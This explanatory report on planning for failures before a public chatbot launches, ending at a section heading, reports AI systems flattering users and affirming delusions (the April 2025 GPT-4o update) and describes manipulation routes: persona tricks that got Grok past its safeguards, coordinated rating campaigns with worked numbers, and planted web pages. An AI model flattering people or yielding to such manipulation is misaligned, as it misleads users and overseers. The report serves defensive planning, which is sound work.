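# Planning for what can go wrong before a public chatbot is released

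## What launch planning for a public chatbot covers

Launch planning for a public chatbot is the work a developer does before release to find out how the chatbot could go wrong and what to do about it. Some of this work concerns the language model, the program that produces the text, such as whether it invents facts, explains how to make a poison or insults people. The rest concerns the chatbot's social ecosystem, meaning the people, groups, automated accounts, platforms, content sources and other AI systems that it affects and that affect it. Even if a model passes every test, the product around it can do harm. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* says that public debate confuses the two, and gives the example of search engines archiving people's chats with AI systems, a harm that requires no fault in the model.

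This report uses an invented chatbot as a running example. The chatbot replies publicly when a user of a social platform tags it in a post, and it can search the web before replying. Readers can give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the developer uses these ratings to update the model. The chatbot posts 1,000,000 replies a day and readers rate 1% of them, so the developer gets 10,000 ratings a day.

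Its nearest real counterpart is Grok, xAI's assistant, which users of the platform X can tag in any thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 user requests paired with Grok's answers from the spring of 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, and 54% asked for information or a fact-check. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, gathered over a million posts from March to October 2025 and found users using Grok as an arbiter in political disputes about candidates in Nigeria, the war in Ukraine or the safety of vaccines. A developer planning such a chatbot should therefore expect many questions in which at least one side has a stake in the answer.

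### Hazard, failure mode, risk scenario, forecast

Suppose a false rumour spreads that a schoolteacher has stolen money from pupils, and the example chatbot confirms it. Planners can make four different statements about this case before launch, but often conflate them in planning documents.

A failure mode is a specific way the chatbot or its use can go wrong. In this example, the chatbot publicly states as fact that an innocent person committed a crime.

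The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of analysing dangerous systems, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the position of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In the teacher's case, the rumour is an outside condition, like the wind, and the hazard is that the chatbot answers questions about living people from posts that nobody has checked. That state may last for months without hurting anyone. The handbook also warns against looking for hazards only among broken parts, since a crew in full control of an aircraft can still fly it into the ground. Likewise, the teacher is accused even though the search tool finds the relevant posts, the model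 summarises them accurately and the platform displays the summary.

A risk scenario joins these pieces into a story with an order. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe it as a logically ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. They want it to name what starts the chain, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between, the safeguards that may work or fail, and the harm at the end. For the teacher it might run as follows. Thirty accounts post the accusation within an hour, before any newspaper has looked into it. A user tags the chatbot and asks whether it is true. The search returns the thirty posts. A filter that looks for insults finds none and lets the reply through. Parents share a screenshot, and the school suspends the teacher. Written out like this, the scenario also shows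 where a developer could step in, for instance by making the filter look for accusations as well as insults. (Touzet and colleagues use "hazard" more loosely, for any source of risk. The handbook's narrower sense is handier for a chatbot because it points to something the developer can change.)

None of this shows how likely the story is. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate change, distinguishes scenarios, which are plausible pictures of the future with no likelihood attached, from forecasts, which describe the outcome their makers consider most likely. For the example chatbot, a forecast might be that 3 in every million replies will falsely accuse a named person during the first month. At a million replies a day, that is 3 false accusations a day, and the developer can count them after a month to check the forecast.

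Touzet and colleagues follow an older definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They treat safety test scores as inputs to a risk estimate rather than as estimates in themselves, because a score doesn't show who will exploit a weakness, against whom, or how that would lead to harm.

### The social ecosystem as layers

The table sorts what surrounds the example chatbot into seven layers, from the single exchange outwards, with one invented failure for each.

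| Layer | A plain failure |
|---|---|
| The single conversation | A user argues for stopping a prescribed medicine, and over twenty messages the chatbot moves from caution to applause. |
| Groups of users | Football fans find a wording that makes the chatbot abuse a rival player. They share it, and by evening thousands have copied it. |
| Automated accounts | One person runs 500 accounts that tag the chatbot under every post by a local politician, burying the discussion in its replies. |
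| The host platform | The platform's ranking shows a wrong reply about polling hours to a million people and the correction to a few hundred. |
| Web pages the chatbot reads | A fraudster publishes a page with a false helpline number for a bank, and the chatbot passes the number on to customers. |
| Feedback channels | Organised users give a thumbs-down to every accurate reply about a vaccine, and the next update makes the answers vaguer. |
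| Other AI agents | Another company's bot repeats the chatbot's guess. The chatbot later finds the repetition and cites it as confirmation. |

The medicine example is a case of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. In coordinated manipulation, many accounts, human or automated, act together to change what a chatbot says or learns. This manipulation can enter at several layers at once. A feedback channel is any route by which public use changes the chatbot, such as ratings, stored memories, or retraining on conversations.

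A small group can dominate the ratings on one topic even when the chatbot receives 10,000 ratings a day. Suppose a disputed topic accounts for 2,000 of the day's million replies. At the usual rate of 1%, ordinary users will rate about 20 of them. If 200 people agree to rate one reply each on that topic, their ratings will outnumber the others ten to one while adding only 2% to the day's total. How much this would change the model depends on how the developer trains on the ratings, but a developer who watches only the overall average would probably not notice it.

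In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three layers of evaluation: what the system can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For misinformation, a test of the system alone can measure how often it gets facts wrong. Whether people believe the errors depends on who reads them and how the product labels them, and whether public knowledge suffers depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. People and society can also affect the system, for example when the opinions of the people who label training data shape the model. Weidinger and colleagues adopt a view from safety engineering that checking components one by one does not suit systems in which software and people interact freely.

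### Why tests of single replies miss the outer layers

Most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and replies and leave out the user, the interface and the setting, according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025). Such tests miss failures even within a single conversation. For example, the reply "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but offensive after a hateful remark, as Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues note in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021). The open models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) gave safe replies 85–100% of the time at the first turn, but sustained pressure exposed failures that the first turn had not. Existing multi-turn tests commonly stop after three to ten turns.

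A chatbot can start to misbehave partway through a conversation even when the user isn't persistently hostile. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, researchers selected 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation came after the opening exchange. Because the researchers chose them for this pattern, the conversations show that such cases occur, but not how common they are.

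A test prompt has one sender and no audience, so it does not reveal failures that arise when people rate a chatbot's replies, repost them, or plant web pages to influence them. Adding more prompts of the same kind does not help, because the causes of these failures lie outside the prompt. People also behave differently in public. Migliarini and colleagues observed that users on X got past Grok's safeguards without technical tricks, by having it adopt a persona or mirror their tone. Their threads averaged about six turns and often had several human participants, while conversations in WildChat, a large collection of private chats, averaged two and a half turns.

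In the same data, Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's answers typically reached small audiences and that 77% of its users called on it only once. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in the same thread. Most public replies therefore pass almost unnoticed, and the outer layers matter for the few that do not. Even a small share of requests can be a large number at high volume. Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of requests as harassment, which would mean 4,000 such requests a day for the example chatbot. Their figures don't cover bots that answer other bots, because they removed replies by other automated accounts, such as the one run by the AI search company Perplexity, before counting.

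The failure rate on test prompts also does not translate into a rate in ordinary use, because, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) points out, developers choose the prompts to be difficult, severe or adversarial. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the paper proposes deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers past real conversations. Hard prompts remain the better way to look for rare and severe failures, but they cannot prove that none are left, a limit that Dinan and colleagues acknowledge in their own test suite.

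### What "foreseeable" can mean

After a bad launch people ask whether the developer could have foreseen it, and the word has at least three meanings.

Launch planning covers three kinds of failure. Some have already happened elsewhere. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in March 2016 for producing offensive language, and developers have had reason since then to expect that a public chatbot could turn abusive. Other failures can be predicted from the design, with or without a precedent. For example, if ratings feed the next update and users rate 1% of replies, a developer can work out how 200 organised people could affect a small topic. The third kind can only be imagined, such as two companies' bots quoting each other's guesses until they cause a bank run. Dinan and colleagues encourage researchers to imagine such failures by asking how a science fiction author would turn their research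 into a dystopian story.

The choice of what "foreseeable" means largely determines who is to blame. If only precedent counts, the first victims of any new failure have nobody to hold responsible, and developers benefit from not looking ahead. If imaginability is enough, every harm was foreseeable, and a developer who wrote down two hundred scenarios looks guiltier than one who wrote down none. Derivability is the fairest of the three, since an outsider can later check it against what the developer knew at the time. Developers can reason from the design of a rating button or a search tool, but much of the model's own behavior cannot be derived this way because, as Touzet and colleagues note, developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic.

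"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" falls between the extremes. It is use that the developer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour or from how other systems behave. The phrase also has legal definitions, but in this plain sense it covers misuse inferred from precedent or by reasoning, but not misuse that is merely imaginable.

Hindsight makes all of these distinctions harder to draw. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) observe that harms are hard to foresee even when they later seem obvious. They read 35 papers from a machine-learning conference that had asked authors to describe possible harms. Some authors counted only war or mass disaster as harm, and some assumed that only users, never developers, have bad intentions. This was a small sample of researchers writing about their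 own work, but it suggests that some harms seem unforeseeable because planners did not consider the people affected. Boyarskaya and colleagues therefore ask by whom a harm is foreseeable, as well as whether and when, since a teacher, for example, could probably have told the developer about school rumours.

### The usual order of work

Published procedures use different headings but mostly follow the same sequence: describe the use, find scenarios in which something could go wrong, rank them, test, mitigate, decide, record, and monitor. All of these steps can be applied to the example chatbot's rating buttons.

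The description covers who will use the chatbot, where, and what can change it. Dinan and colleagues begin their eight-part framework with the intended use and audience, and also ask about unintended uses and audiences. For the example chatbot, the description includes the fact that strangers' ratings alter the model. Recording this early helps because the developer can still easily remove the rating buttons or change what they do.

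The developer next identifies scenarios in which the chatbot could go wrong. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends drawing them from published work and from open-ended red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, and then using them to design the tests. Starting with scenarios helps address a complaint by Touzet and colleagues that existing risk estimates depend more on which measurements are available than on which scenarios matter most. For example, a developer with a good toxicity test and no test for organised rating will tend to measure toxicity, even if organised rating matters more.

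Planners rank scenarios to decide which get attention first. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had 234 lay people rate written scenarios for severity, plausibility, magnitude and how specifically they affect vulnerable groups. They chose lay raters partly because earlier studies had found experts prone to wishful thinking about technology. On these criteria, the vaccine campaign from the table would probably rank above the football insults, which are more likely but do less damage.

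The developer then tests the scenario, perhaps by adding 200 hostile ratings to a copy of the training data and comparing the updated model with the old one. If the answers shift, the developer might add a mitigation, such as a limit on how much any one group of accounts can count for on a topic, and test whether it works. If it doesn't, the result may be launch-blocking, meaning the release stops until someone resolves the problem. The developer can also stage the release instead of simply approving or blocking it, giving access to small groups first and to more people only if the results are acceptable. The developer records all this in internal files and, in shorter form, in a system card, the public document that reports its safety testing.

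The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out much the same sequence. Its safety chapter is voluntary and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to endanger society at large. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to identifying such risks, writing scenarios for each, analysing the risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, mitigating them, and reporting to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market. They also commit to tracking serious incidents afterwards. The list puts the acceptance decision before mitigation, but in practice a developer has to repeat these steps because mitigation changes the risk being judged.

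Launch planning also covers monitoring after release. For the rating buttons, this would mean counting ratings by topic and account age, and holding back an update whenever one small topic suddenly receives ten times its usual number.

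## Case reports of chatbot launches that went wrong

The best way for a planner to get colleagues to take a possible failure seriously is to point to a launch where it happened. Reports on failed launches can also show where the planning failed. Suppose organised users of the example chatbot use its rating buttons to vote down accurate replies about a vaccine until the answers become vague. The team may not have thought of this (*not imagined*), or may have written the scenario down but never tested it (*imagined but not tested*). A tester may have seen the answers getting vaguer, but managers released the update anyway because readers liked it overall (*noticed but outweighed*). Or the developer may have confirmed the fault and left the ratings switched on (*known but not acted on*). The remedies differ, since more testing would not help a developer who already had the result and overruled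 it.

### Tay

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company designed Tay to talk with users and pick up their habits of speech, and hoped to learn how to make its software better at conversation. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

Peter Lee published Microsoft's account two days after Tay's launch. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes him as saying that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability, and took full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility. Microsoft also had a reassuring precedent in XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it released in China in 2014. Millions of young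 people there exchanged messages with it every day, according to press reports cited in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

The filters suggest that Microsoft expected some offensive content. According to Lee, the team had not imagined that a group of people would work together to produce it. The user studies were unlikely to reveal this, because people who take part in a company's study have little reason to organise against the product.

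Lee argued in the same post that developers cannot fully predict how people will misuse an interactive system without learning from mistakes, so they have to improve it step by step with many people, often in public. MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* reprinted part of the post.

Miller and colleagues argue that not knowing how a program will behave does not excuse whoever releases it. They say software that changes in response to its users always has this kind of vulnerability, so its developers should expect behaviour they cannot predict. Microsoft should first have tried Tay on volunteers in a controlled setting. Once Tay was public, staff should have checked its posts before they appeared, at least for the first day. The attackers would then have had no audience and would not have known whether their efforts were working.

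Both sides wrote after the event, so their accounts may show hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. Readers can guard against this by asking whether anyone gave the warning beforehand, whether it was specific enough to change the plan, and how often the same warning proved wrong elsewhere.

Miller and colleagues had published warnings before the launch. They quote their own papers from 2008 and 2011, which held developers responsible for the harmful behaviour of learning software and asked for programs that were "boringly predictable". But the quoted passages apply to learning software in general and mention neither organised users nor social media. A developer who followed them literally would have had the same reason to cancel XiaoIce, which millions of people were using. Checking posts before they are published is better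 advice, since it works whatever the attackers try. But at ten seconds a reply, checking the example chatbot's million daily replies would take about 2,800 hours of work a day, so a developer could do it only during a small first release.

The word "fully" makes Lee's claim hard to dispute, since no developer can predict every misuse, but Microsoft might still have predicted this one. If a chatbot learns its speech from strangers on a public network, strangers who agree on what to teach it can choose what it says. Microsoft could have inferred that from the design, without any precedent or any fact it learned only after launch, though the inference looks easy now partly because of hindsight.

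The blogger Smerity disputes the story that the internet corrupted Tay. Smerity argues that many of the worst tweets came from text already in the training data, and that Tay may not have learned from its users at all after launch. Smerity also notes that no details of the underlying technology were public. If Smerity is right, Microsoft could have found much of the problem by searching its own data, and the failure was due more to poor testing than to a failure to foresee what users might do. Tay would also be a weak example of the dangers of software that learns. Planners who cite Tay as proof that users can retrain a chatbot in a day are relying mostly on Microsoft's description of its own failure.

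### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

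OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

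Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.74. If the shares change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.74. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the individual scores haven't changed.

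The update went through OpenAI's usual review before release. The table lists the main checks.

| Check | What it examined | How it bore on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
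| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | They were not looking for flattery of ordinary users |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small share of users, compared with the existing version | Users seemed to like the new version |

The A/B test was a weak safeguard against flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will also do well when they rate it. The developer of the example chatbot therefore cannot use the rating buttons both to train an update and to decide whether it is safe.

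OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not test for it before releasing an update to the model. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to weigh the update's good metrics against some testers' unease, and it chose to launch. It later called this the wrong decision.

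The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Press reports describe a clearer internal warning than OpenAI does. *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable* says the newspaper found that the team responsible for the model's tone judged the new version too sycophantic and advised against release, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. OpenAI says that testers had not explicitly flagged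 sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

In both accounts, this is a case of *noticed but outweighed*, but the remedies differ. OpenAI needed a test that could measure what the testers sensed if they had only a vague feeling, or a rule about who can stop a launch if they had named the fault. The company had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and employees speaking months later may remember their doubts as sharper than they were. A written objection from before 24 April would settle which account is right.

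Signs of trouble also came from outside the review. The *Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The critical commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also treats the reinforcement of users' delusions as an existing pattern that the update made much worse, though its evidence is largely anecdotal. A developer that reviews an update only against test sets can miss such complaints about the version already in use.

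### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with behaviour, such as deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

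The promise to measure sycophancy is the easiest to check, and OpenAI kept it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gave sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had withdrawn the April version of GPT-4o months before, so the baseline was not an unusually bad model.

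OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This probably helped, but it makes the test results harder to interpret. If the training and test scores both miss the same kinds of flattery, a model can improve on both while still flattering people in those ways.

OpenAI took longer to introduce tests for emotional reliance. The August GPT-5 system card described it as hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included tests for it. The addendum covered a model launched on 3 October, about five months after the company had admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process.

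The most important promise, to stop a launch on qualitative evidence alone, is much harder for outsiders to verify. System cards describe models that OpenAI released, so an update stopped because of testers' doubts would not have one. The cards also give readers little evidence to weigh against the test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that its results come from offline evaluations unless it says otherwise, and offline evaluations had generally looked good in April 2025.

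### Air Canada and MyCity

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same website which stated that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week.

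In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. But the airline did not pay, and the dispute went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

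The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not show whether the chatbot used a language model or what testing was done before launch. It is also unclear whether the airline failed to anticipate the error or anticipated it but did not test for it. A simple test would have been to ask the chatbot about each fare policy and compare its answers with the policy pages it links to.

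New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to tell business owners about local rules. It used Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 city web pages. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." Rakesh Malhotra, whose company had worked on the chatbot, recalled that the question in every conversation with Kim's team had been how to get to yes. They worked through concerns, he said, but not to slow the project down.

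Later that month reporters showed that the chatbot was telling people that illegal practices were allowed. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it told businesses they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The law forbids the first two and allows the third only in rare circumstances. The system searched a set of documents and wrote a reply from what it found. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, explain that such systems become less likely to find all the relevant documents as the collection grows, and that the model may misstate its sources or invent something that contradicts them.

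New York City kept its business chatbot online. Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who called it a clearly marked pilot and said it had given thousands of people accurate answers. Officials added a more prominent warning against using its replies as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

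It is unclear what the city tested before launch. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the office gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which was too brief for them to tell whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The auditors' own tests found many such answers. The chatbot told them that it had no information about where a restaurant could put its rubbish, then answered in detail when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the reply. The auditors recommended red teaming, but the office rejected the recommendation, saying it already did this.

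The auditors and the city also disagreed about how satisfied users were. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of the people who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is roughly the share of dissatisfied users if everyone who left no rating was satisfied. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because people with complaints may be more likely to leave a rating, and a shopkeeper who receives a confident wrong answer about tips may be satisfied with it. The city separately claimed over 95% accuracy, but when the auditors recalculated the August figures using all the questions people had asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7%.

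MyCity belongs under *known but not acted on*, although the city did correct some answers and limit the questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025, a year after the first reports of illegal advice, the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services even though its answers were still inconsistent. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut the chatbot down to save money and called it "functionally unusable". It was offline by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first reports. No rule required the city to withdraw the chatbot once its error rate passed a certain level, so officials could always promise that it would improve.

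### How LILAC turns incidents into a checklist

Stanley and Lettie's report introduced LILAC, the List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots, to condense such cases for planners who don't have time to read hundreds of them. Stanley and Lettie work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. In June 2024 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, for "chatbot" or "LLM" and found 135 incidents. They kept the 52 in which someone had conversed with a system and its output had caused harm or plausibly could have, including the Tay, Air Canada and MyCity incidents.

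Stanley and Lettie grouped these incidents into ten categories of risk. Seven concern what the chatbot produces, such as false information, bad advice, leaked data and toxic content. The other three concern its role as a person or partner, for instance when users form emotional bonds with it. They then collected 30 mitigations from research papers, commercial tools and interviews, and arranged most of them by the stage of a conversation where they apply, from processing the user's message to displaying the reply. Because each mitigation misses some problems, they suggest that developers combine several that miss different ones.

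To use the list, a developer picks a risk, considers the mitigations at each stage, and records which ones they choose. Stanley and Lettie work through a case based on an eating-disorder charity's chatbot that gave harmful diet advice. The developer could have the chatbot refuse questions on certain topics and answer others with text that staff have approved. They could also instruct the model to avoid predictable kinds of bad advice, compare answers from several models, and have an expert check replies. For the example chatbot, approved text would suit questions about polling hours but would not help with a new rumour about a teacher.

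The list would have been useful to New York. The Air Canada and MyCity failures both fall under its heading for false information about a policy that the user acts on, and the suggested mitigations include approved answers to high-stakes questions. The city relied heavily on disclaimers instead. Stanley and Lettie say that controlled studies do not support the benefits deployers expect from disclaimers, and that cautious wording in the chatbot's replies may work better.

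LILAC is less useful for failures that start in the social ecosystem, because it classifies incidents mainly by what the chatbot said. It lists Tay under discriminatory language and leaves out the coordinated attack that Microsoft blamed. None of its 30 mitigations specifically addresses groups of accounts acting together. One mitigation is to collect user feedback, but its entry for things to watch out for is blank. Seven months later, OpenAI's use of feedback in training helped to produce the GPT-4o failure. LILAC does record closely related incidents under emotional bonds, where two chatbots affirmed users' destructive thoughts, one before a man's suicide and the other before another man's attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

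The links between risks and mitigations are also partly guesswork. Stanley and Lettie linked a mitigation to a risk if they found an example of someone using it for that purpose or could explain to each other how it might reasonably help. They point out that most reports about users' wellbeing presume harm without firm evidence of it. The list is therefore better for finding omissions in a plan than for estimating how much safer the plan makes a chatbot.

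MITRE has since begun to turn the categories into tests. Its *List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots*, a software toolkit, contains 23 measures of problematic output, each written as instructions for a language model that grades a chatbot's replies. This makes it easier to check a new chatbot for old failures. But a list built from news reports up to mid-2024 can't include new kinds of failure, such as the misuse of Grok's image editing on X, until they happen.

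### What case reports leave out

Nobody writes case reports about launches where the planning worked. If a developer anticipates organised abuse and blocks it, the public sees an ordinary chatbot. Case reports can therefore show that a precaution was missing before a disaster, but not how often developers launched without it and came to no harm.

Post-mortems of failures can't show how reliable testers' unease is as a warning, which matters because the lesson people usually draw from GPT-4o is that developers should listen to uneasy testers. Suppose a developer releases 100 updates. Testers are uneasy about 20 of them, 2 of those 20 go badly, and the other 98 updates go well. If the developer publishes post-mortems only on the two failures, and both mention uneasy testers, readers will think that unease is an almost perfect warning, although it was a false alarm 18 times out of 20. It would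 still be a useful warning, since 10% of the updates that made testers uneasy went badly, compared with 2% of all updates, and a week's delay may do little harm. But to know this, the developer has to keep records of what testers said about the updates that went well. In its post-mortem, OpenAI mentioned five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 but did not say how testers had felt about each of them.

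Publicity also affects which failures are recorded. MyCity's errors became a case because reporters questioned the chatbot about six months after its launch. A failure that fits in a screenshot reaches the news more easily than a chatbot's tendency to be slightly too agreeable across thousands of private conversations. The 52 incidents in LILAC also do not include a count of the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so a planner cannot use them to estimate how likely a failure is. A developer needs failure rates from ordinary use to do that, and deployment simulation tries to estimate those rates before release.

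## Coordinated manipulation observed in deployed systems

Microsoft blamed Tay's failure in 2016 on a coordinated attack, but planners can learn little from that one disputed case about what organised groups can do to chatbots now. Such a group could try to manipulate the example chatbot by talking to it in public, rating its replies, publishing web pages that it later retrieves or trains on, or sending AI agents to interact with it. Researchers have repeatedly measured how working chatbots handle planted web pages. For ratings and AI agents, planners still have to rely mostly on calculations and reasoning.

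### Public conversation

Accounts that talk to a chatbot can change its later behaviour if the developer retrains it on conversations or lets it store memories. They can also change a reply without retraining or stored memories, by filling the thread and search results that the chatbot reads before answering. In the schoolteacher example, thirty posts were enough to do this.

There is little evidence of coordinated manipulation in deployed systems. Microsoft and the blogger Smerity disagree about whether Tay learned from its attackers. Users of X have persuaded Grok to ignore its safeguards without needing to organise, so their success doesn't show what a coordinated group could add. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. The people behind them were using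 ChatGPT to influence others and were not trying to change its answers. Still, the bans show that a developer can sometimes recognise linked accounts.

The worry about public conversation is false consensus. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to believe, and that a crowd's judgement is only reliable if its members judge independently. A chatbot is likewise misled by false consensus if it treats thirty agreeing posts as thirty independent judgements when they are coordinated.

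However, posting in large volumes often does little to influence human readers. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This is only partly reassuring for the example chatbot, because it may read posts that most people never see and repeat them to people who would not have looked for them.

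### Ratings and other feedback

The GPT-4o update showed that users' ratings can contribute to unwanted changes in a chatbot's behaviour even when nobody organises the raters. If 2,000 coordinated accounts each held five conversations a day with the example chatbot and rated every one, they would add 10,000 ratings to the usual 10,000 and so supply half the new total. But if each conversation consists of one reply, they would account for only 10,000 of 1,010,000 conversations, or about 1%. Someone watching a chart of daily traffic would probably take this for ordinary variation.

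The less often ordinary users rate their conversations, the more influence the group has. If ordinary users hold *N* conversations and rate a share *r* of them, a group that rates all *c* of its own conversations supplies *c* / (*c* + *rN*) of the ratings, and reaches half when *c* equals *rN*. The group would need 200 accounts to reach half if ordinary users rated 0.1% of their conversations, and 20,000 if they rated 10%.

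The group's ratings might just add noise if they were spread evenly over all topics, but they would outnumber ordinary ratings 500 to one if the group aimed them at one small disputed topic that gets about 20 ordinary ratings a day.

The developer could count only one rating per account per day. If ordinary raters seldom rate more than once a day, the group's share would fall from 50% to about 17% (2,000 of 12,000 ratings). Random sampling would work better. The developer could ask for a rating after a random 1% of conversations and ignore all other ratings when training. The group would get about 100 requests and answer them all. Ordinary users would get 10,000 and answer perhaps a fifth, which gives 2,000 ratings, so the group would supply about 5% of the total.

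These calculations show how exposed a chatbot is to manipulation, but they don't measure how often anyone manipulates it. Outsiders can't see who rates a chatbot's replies, so developers would have to use their own records to report how often this happens.

### Web pages the chatbot retrieves

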